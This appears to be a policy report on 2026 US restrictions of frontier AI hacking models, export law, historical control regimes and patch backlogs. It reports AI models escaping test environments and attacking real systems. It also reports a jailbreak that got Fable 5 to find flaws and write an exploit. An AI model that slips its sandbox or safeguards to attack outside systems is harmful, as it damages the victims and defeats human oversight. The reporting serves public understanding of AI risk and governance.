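The immediate cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With it, they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

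### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest early account of the government's reasons. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused when the administration then asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks called the order a reluctant last resort and said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

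That evening, Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the flaws as minor, already known and within reach of other public models, and complained that the government had given it only spoken evidence. It said no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases across the industry would essentially stop.

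Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in restoring its product, so this evidence is not neutral. But a security researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings reached a similar conclusion. R Street, a free-market think tank, quoted her as saying that the Amazon team had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

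These tests don't fully resolve the government's concern. Officials could reasonably have feared that one way past the safeguards meant there were others, which might give users access to everything Mythos 5 could do. Nobody could have ruled that out three days after the launch. But the US government and UK AISI had both helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, so officials had already had a chance to object.

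The two sides also disagree about what the order was based on. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, would neither confirm nor deny this to a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026), adding that the government had evaluated the risks itself. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

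Yet Anthropic reported at the end of June that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If they already thought so on 12 June, it is hard to see how their work supported the order. But they may have reached that view only after two more weeks of testing, and outsiders can't tell which is true without seeing the evaluation.

### How using a model became an export

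The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could help a foreign military. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through regulations that normally list the controlled items publicly. BIS can act faster by privately sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once. Letters about chips have usually concerned sales to particular buyers, often in China.

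Applying this law to people who chat with an AI model takes three steps:

1. The model counts as "technology" under the regulations.
2. Letting someone use the model counts as "releasing" that technology to them.
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

On this reasoning, if a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens Fable 5 in Seattle, Anthropic has exported the model to Canada.

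Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The order applied to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. An AI company may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but it rarely knows their nationality. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, points out that blocking users by country is far easier than blocking them by nationality. Even a perfect block on foreign internet connections would not have stopped a Canadian in Seattle. Because the order took effect immediately and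 carried criminal penalties, Anthropic's safest option was to shut out Americans too.

### Arguments over whether the order was legal

Critics mainly dispute the second step. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the model's weights, design or code, so Anthropic has released nothing. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, and that companies have relied on those opinions since.

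The House of Representatives also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of American technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS could already do so.

Another problem is that Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies, whereas the rule on military intelligence covers a limited set of countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

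Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, still thought the government's authority was plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer could therefore be controlled technology if it helped someone build such a tool. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

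The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to Claude, which helps the government's case. But the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though people can, with effort, work backwards from it to the source code.

The government's case is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights amounts to giving them the model. It is weakest for ordinary customers in allied countries, and far more customers than employees lost access. The administration's legal position might have been stronger if it had kept the Biden-era rule that put model weights on the public control list, but it scrapped that rule in 2025.

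Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. A company facing criminal penalties cannot wait for a judge to rule before it complies, so an order can keep a model off the market for weeks even if its legality is doubtful.

### The models return

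The government eased restrictions on the more dangerous model first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to named organisations and their foreign staff, and to let its own foreign employees use the model, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained restricted. This sequence makes sense if officials were worried about who could use the capability, because they had approved each organisation using Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

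Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

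Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. By Anthropic's measure, it stopped the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. The company made several wider promises too:

- Government testers would get earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models.
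- Anthropic would assign its own technical staff to help with those tests.
- It would notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and send them its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It would provide computing power for government testing and research.

Some of this continued work Anthropic had begun before the restrictions. But officials now had a commitment that covered models Anthropic had not yet built, and they could enforce it by threatening another shutdown.

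### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The article's unnamed source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

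Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for OpenAI's new model, according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to 20 partners it did not name (Quartz, 2026). Other organisations had no way to apply, according to the law firm Steptoe.

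OpenAI complied but objected publicly. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the company did not want government approval of its customers to become "the long-term default". CAISI tested the model further, with OpenAI's experts in Washington to answer questions, and the company announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

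Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release their models.

### Who chooses the first users

Companies originally chose which organisations could try their most powerful hacking models. On 17 July CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration had taken over that choice for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises CNBC's report. The White House said that participation was voluntary. Under the June order, officials and developers were supposed to choose the organisations together, so a government veto would go further than the order did.

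Officials have some good reasons to want a say in who gets access. They may know which power company is most exposed, or that an applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service. But they could also use that influence to do favours, as Frazier and Rozenshtein warned.

Kessler's testimony to Congress that month casts doubt on the word "voluntary". A Democratic member asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order.

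### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies until the start of August to design the voluntary reviews. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was finished, and the next day White House staff went through it with companies. The staff had let companies comment on an earlier draft, but did not let anyone at the meeting scan or photograph the final version. Axios reported that some companies that are supposed to follow the framework are therefore working largely from memory.

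Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended. According to Axios, it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, which is a serious gap because a review before release is the only chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model. The administration may have concluded that a voluntary scheme could do little about the leading open models, since many are Chinese. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two of the leading Chinese open models.

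The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some questions outsiders could not answer, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to UK AISI, which depends on American companies for the models it tests.

Secrecy may also undermine the scheme. Some in the industry worry that companies absent from the briefings will stay out because they know too little about it (Semafor). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public (Fortune, 2026). The government has a good reason to keep its hacking tests classified, but that reason does not apply to basic facts such as how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the result.

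### The autumn releases

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, so by the company's own measure it was more dangerous than GPT-5.6. Yet OpenAI itself appears to have set the limits on it. The company slowed the release to add safety tests, then launched Astra on 3 September for selected organisations in Daybreak and promised it to paying customers within days. It kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

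Anthropic also imposed some access restrictions itself. According to AWS (2026), it designated Fable 5.1, released around the same time, as a "Covered Model", a category with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access. Lutnick had used the same term for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in his June letter. By 9 September, FedScoop (2026) reported, Anthropic was offering Fable 5.1 to government customers, although the company was still in court with the Pentagon.

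Stronger models followed in November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the 9th, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-month. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, full 30-day reviews of Google's models would have overlapped. No government restriction on any of the three models had become public by early December. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was open only to selected users in late October, but this is weak evidence of government pressure because companies stage launches for many reasons.

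The autumn may have been quieter because officials relaxed once companies were submitting models early and adding safeguards. Or officials may still have been setting limits, but in private and before each launch. If CNBC's report about Daybreak was right, for example, the White House may have approved the organisations that received Astra first.

### The debate over de facto licensing

The June order states that it does not create any licensing requirement. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Conner, Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the administration created one anyway by deciding who gets early access to a model and when the public may use it. On this view, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

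This complaint extends beyond the president's opponents. Conner works for a liberal think tank, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick announced his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which also supports their view.

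The White House can reply that OpenAI consented and that no company has faced a penalty for skipping a review. A formal licensing system could also be slower and more burdensome. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

The critics are right about June and early July. Anthropic could not bring back Fable 5 until Lutnick withdrew his order, and OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.6 only after government tests and meetings. The evidence for the autumn is much weaker, because the companies appear to have set the known limits on Astra and Fable 5.1 themselves.

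Many people on both sides accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, and disagree mainly about how it should do so. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but wants disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A contributor to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* who supports AI oversight complained that the administration had chosen "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

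### Was capability the cause?

If capability alone led to restrictions, officials would have treated equally capable models alike. The table compares the main US cases.

| Case | Evidence of ability | Who had access or was about to get it | Known government restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards, 2025 | Ambiguous test results | The public | None |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Completed a simulated attack on a company network | About 50 organisations, with 70 more planned | Informal objection to the 70 |
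| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Better than Mythos Preview at hacking; reported jailbreak of Fable 5 | The public (Fable 5) | Licence required for all foreigners |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | "Mythos-like", according to an unnamed source | The public, within days | Request to limit it to approved partners |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | Selected organisations, then paying customers | None |

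Astra is the clearest evidence that capability alone was not enough to lead to government restrictions, although any private limits would weaken that evidence. GPT-5.5 is further evidence. It was on sale to the public in June, and some people argued that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on comparable models. Just Security asked at the time why Anthropic's models had been singled out.

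Hostility to Anthropic can't explain all the restrictions, because OpenAI was on good terms with the White House and also had to limit a launch two weeks after the June order. The administration may still have wanted to punish Anthropic, which was suing it over the Pentagon's blacklisting. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out.

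It may help to explain why the government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. OpenAI received a request after weeks of discussion, while Anthropic received an order on a Friday evening, with penalties attached and no reasons given. The difference could also have an innocent explanation. Fable 5 was already on sale and, if Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had already refused a request. OpenAI also had a strong reason to agree after seeing the shutdown. The restriction on OpenAI is not fully independent evidence about the government's motives, since officials may have wanted to avoid looking vindictive.

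Sacks blamed Anthropic's own publicity, saying that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". The warnings did make officials pay attention. But when OpenAI openly declared that Astra had reached the company's Critical level, no known restriction followed.

Capability probably made officials willing to act, and doubts about safeguards determined when they acted. The dispute with Anthropic may have affected how severely they acted. These are judgements about likelihood, because there are few cases and much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources. Internal Commerce Department documents could overturn them.

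### Biology in 2025

The government could legally have restricted AI models in 2025 if it had been willing to stretch export law as it did a year later. BIS used an is-informed letter to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the month before Anthropic added its safeguards against biological weapons. A lack of authority therefore does not explain why officials left the models unrestricted.

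A better explanation is that the test results were ambiguous and the companies had already added safeguards. A break-in on a simulated network gives officials clearer evidence to react to.

Biological defences take so long to build that officials who wait for a biological demonstration as clear as the hacking ones may act too late. The tests in the June order cover only hacking, but Axios' description of the August framework mentions national security risks in general, which might include biological ones.

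### Models that entered real systems

Between July and September 2026, companies disclosed that their models had attacked real systems. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked a company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

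The federal response was mild. The White House presented its framework in early August, after the Hugging Face attack became public, but Axios reported that the final version included no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. In September Trump asked the companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and no access restriction is known to have followed.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that demonstrated abilities don't lead to restrictions, because the developers' own tests caused these incidents and limiting customers' access would not have prevented them. The relevant controls would have been rules on how companies isolate their models, or a duty to tell the government about such incidents within days, like the one in the proposed FRONTIER Act.

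Companies and testers did more to restrain themselves. UK AISI had temporarily paused its riskiest hacking tests, and in October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain tested the same models as the United States and restricted none of them. UK AISI had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost the model on 12 June with everyone else. The US decision showed how little control an ally has over the American models it relies on. It also angered Europeans, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations.

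The EU has a more formal power. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Developers can challenge these decisions in court, a protection similar to those Amodei and Conner want in the United States. No recall order had become public by early December. Europe's clearest case of a demonstrated capability leading to a ban involves apps that make fake nude images. These apps harm individuals but have little to do with national security.

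China already requires something close to a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and pass a security assessment, before offering them to the Chinese public. The rules focus on chatbot output, especially political content. They predate models like Mythos, so they are not a response to hacking ability.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States can't stop the spread of advanced AI through export controls, but could regulate it at home, as China and European countries do, without stifling competition. Chinese open-weight models support the first part of their argument, because export licences, which can stop American companies from serving foreigners, don't prevent Americans from downloading a model such as Kimi K3. After the controls on Fable 5 ended, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security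 Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters that there was "still a question mark" over how Washington would handle equally dangerous Chinese models in the American market.

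## Do access restrictions hold, and what do they cost?

Governments tried to restrict dangerous knowledge long before they tried to restrict AI models. American controls on nuclear weapons have lasted for 80 years, while American controls on encryption collapsed within a decade of strong encryption reaching home computers. AI models share features with both technologies. Restricting a model can give defenders a few months before an unrestricted model matches it, so the restriction's value depends on how much they can repair in that time.

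### Nuclear secrecy

Nuclear physicists began keeping research secret before any government told them to. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing research on fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its measurements in *Nature* that spring. Within days two German scientists wrote to their country's army about the possibility of a new explosive. The historian Spencer Weart describes the episode in "Scientists with a Secret" (1976).

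A second attempt worked better. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues held back their papers on plutonium until 1946. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

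Congress made this voluntary secrecy compulsory with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave the government ownership of the uranium and plutonium that can power a bomb, and of nearly every plant that made them. It also restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons". This data was secret from the moment anyone thought of it until officials released it.

Secrets about the atomic bomb's design leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Controls on materials held much better. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked a few physicists with new doctorates to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in under three years. They could not have built it without plutonium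 or enriched uranium, which are extremely expensive to make. About four-fifths of the wartime project's budget went to the two sites that produced them.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties and alliances helped limit the spread, but they would have been much harder to enforce if anyone could have made a bomb from ordinary materials.

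### The encryption controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The NSA dominated the subject until academics began to publish advanced methods in the 1970s. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineers' association, warning that a planned conference might break arms export law. The agency said he had sent the letter on his own initiative. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' papers at the conference himself, to shield them from legal trouble. The next year the government put secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications, then lifted both within months. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau recount these disputes in *Privacy on the Line* (1998). The NSA eventually settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers sent it their papers before publication.

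In the 1990s the dispute moved to commercial products. US law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies generally sold foreigners software with 40-bit keys, which allow only about a trillion combinations. In August 1995 a French student with access to about 120 workstations broke a message protected by such a key in eight days. Much stronger encryption was already abroad by then, because copies of PGP, a free program with far longer keys, had crossed borders almost as soon as Phil Zimmermann released it in 1991. Supporters later printed its code in a book, which Americans could legally export, and programmers overseas scanned it back into computers.

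Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. An appeals panel ruled in May 1999 that the export licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained his speech. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government let companies export most consumer encryption after a single review, so the ruling never became a final precedent.

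Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuit. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999, and American companies complained that they were losing sales to them. The controls did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of a decade. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

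### Where AI models fit

Nuclear controls lasted because bomb material was scarce, few organisations could make it and there was almost no commercial demand for bombs. Controls on encryption were harder to sustain because it required only mathematics and an ordinary computer, banks and online shops badly wanted it, and copying it was free. The table shows how these conditions apply to AI.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Closed AI models | Open-weight AI models |
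|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | Advanced chips | Advanced chips for training, far fewer to run a copy |
| Producers | One country until 1949 | Thousands of programmers | A handful of leading companies | Several companies, many of them Chinese |
| Commercial demand | Almost none | High | Very high | Very high |
| Copying | Very hard | Trivial | Requires stealing the weights or imitating the answers | Trivial |
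| Result of controls | Slow spread | Collapse by 2000 | Effective for weeks in June 2026; no longer test yet | Little effect after release |

A closed model runs in data centres that its developer controls, so a government can cut off every user with one letter, as one did with Fable 5. In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that AI is easier to control than encryption was because it depends on vast, expensive infrastructure and its developers need the government's goodwill. He thinks a government could keep its control for a long time by using the most advanced AI to watch for rivals, though he doesn't welcome the prospect.

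His argument is convincing for American companies. It works less well for Chinese developers, whom Washington can slow down by withholding chips but cannot order to keep a model private. Once they publish the weights, a model is as easy to copy as PGP was. It may not need special hardware for long. Epoch AI found in a 2025 analysis, listed in its *Open-weight models*, that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

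### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction on one model loses most of its value once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The leading open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2 came out. On AISI's simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

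American testers at CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, and that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks. But in its full assessment, CAISI called the model "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" (CAISI). By October the best open model was GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI placed six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking. These assessments used different methods, so it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

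If the same lag holds for Mythos Preview, an open model should match it four to seven months after its announcement, between early August and early November 2026. UK AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps that open models might not repeat so soon. Limiting access to Mythos Preview may also have lengthened the lag, since rivals could not easily train their own models on its answers.

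Defenders need time to find a flaw, write a fix and install it. In May Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to fix. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported that organisations studied by the telecoms company Verizon took a median of 43 days to install a fix fully, up from 32 a year earlier. At these speeds, if a researcher reports a flaw on the first day of a restriction, about half of the affected organisations will have fully installed the fix 57 days later.

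Suppose the number of exposed organisations then keeps halving every 43 days. If an unrestricted equivalent appears after G days, the share still exposed on that day is:

share exposed = ½^((G − 14) / 43)

| Days until an unrestricted equivalent appears | Share still exposed | Last day to report a flaw and have half protected in time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (the longest US review) | 77% | None |
| 120 (about four months) | 18% | Day 63 |
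| 210 (about seven months) | 4% | Day 153 |

On these figures, a 30-day review gives defenders very little time to repair software, even if it helps testers. Going from four months to seven would cut the exposed share by about three-quarters.

The assumption of steady halving is optimistic. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% the year before. Some organisations never install the fix, so a longer restriction doesn't help them. Verizon's data end in October 2025, before Mythos added thousands of flaws to the list awaiting fixes.

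Attackers may not need an equivalent of the restricted model. When an open-source project publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this with Firefox, turning security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A restriction therefore helps most while a flaw is secret, and the speed of updates matters more once it is public.

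The gap can also be much shorter if another American company offers something similar. While Mythos 5 was offline in June, OpenAI made its hacking model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, and Axios reported that it outscored Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. The security company AISLE said its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests.

### What defenders repaired in 2026

Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than people could fix them. Anthropic said that by 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of fixes into one release.

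These companies employ engineers to maintain their own code, but the volunteers who maintain much open-source software could not keep up. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. One repaired flaw, in a security library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, could have let an attacker forge the certificate that shows a website is genuine.

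The backlog then grew. Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws of all severities that it had reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November. It knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. Even if all those fixes came after 7 April, the projects fixed only about three flaws a day, and the remaining 4,458 would take about four years at that rate. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because many reports were recent and Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix. But its models had also flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms had had time to review only 6,376 of them, and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed.

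Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that the company was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, because attackers could use them. It now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check the details against the original record.

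The restriction was only partly responsible for these repairs. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair over 2,100 flaws in their own software. Anthropic itself says the bottleneck is now a lack of people to check and fix flaws. If so, paying for more maintainers might protect more software than extending a restriction by a month.

### Interrupted customers and wary allies

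When the government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, defenders lost the models along with everyone else. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that many firms build products on such models, so a shutdown can also affect people who have never dealt with the developer. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) warned companies outside the United States that they might lose tools essential to their work. One security researcher told Axios that as Chinese models improved, restrictions on American ones could leave defenders less able to anticipate new attacks.

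A company worried about losing access can turn to an open-weight model, which no government can switch off. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's escaped models attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open-weight models can also cost less. UK AISI estimated that a long attack simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was also weaker.

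It is less clear how many customers have switched because of the restrictions. Senate Democrats claimed in August that confusion over the rules was pushing American companies towards Chinese models, Fortune (2026) reported. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) suggested that the restrictions might help Chinese rivals win foreign sales. The senators oppose the administration and Stratfor was making a prediction, so neither claim is strong evidence that the restrictions have already driven customers away. The low prices of Chinese models would have attracted some customers anyway.

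Allied governments had complaints even before the June shutdown. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) reports hearing foreign diplomats object that Project Glasswing was at first open only to American participants. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the shutdown "another wake-up call" for Europe. Some 46 countries were already spending public money on about 135 projects to develop their own AI, and the shutdown gave supporters of such projects a good example to cite.

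Kerry expects the distrust caused by the Anthropic order to last, as distrust of the United States did after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of foreigners' internet traffic in 2013. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary at the time. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. European judges have since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

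The nuclear case supports him. The Atomic Energy Act cut Britain off from American nuclear technology, even though British scientists had helped to build the American bomb. Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and the two countries resumed full cooperation on weapons only in 1958. The Act was meant to keep the technology in American hands, but it encouraged a second Western nuclear programme.

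The US framework lets "trusted partners" see a model early, but allies still don't know whether they qualify. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government did (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. An ally outside the group might have to wait until the public release to start looking for flaws in its own hospitals and power stations.

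### Open-weight models and small developers

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models from reviews, and according to Axios, it also explicitly states that nothing in it should restrict these models after their release. Officials can still examine them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

Defenders of open models argue that openness helps security. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly, according to The Next Web. The figures on slow repairs support Papadatos's view, at least for now, though Hugging Face's own defence shows that openness can help when the defender has skilled staff.

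The exemption for open models may not last. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that if officials review these models, they will have to assume that attackers can remove the safeguards, and few powerful models could then pass. They want CAISI to develop tests for open models now, so that an alarmed government has an alternative to banning them. Leicht suggests that supporters of open models should fund research into permanently removing dangerous skills. If that proved possible, a developer could publish a model that writes good software but is useless for attacking a bank.

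The exemption could help or hurt small developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some people expect it to help companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. Others fear that cautious customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could volunteer a model for review.

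Many small companies also had to guess at the rules. Semafor reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. On 9 September, about 28 groups from left and right called for the rules to be published. They warned in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that showing the rules only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and enable regulatory capture. However, Fortune (2026) reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August briefing.

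The direct burden on most small developers is probably light for now, because their models are not advanced enough to qualify. A company about to reach the frontier faces a greater risk, because it would have to plan a launch without knowing whether the framework covered its model or how long a review might take, while its larger competitors had seen the rules.

### Will companies stop reporting dangerous abilities?

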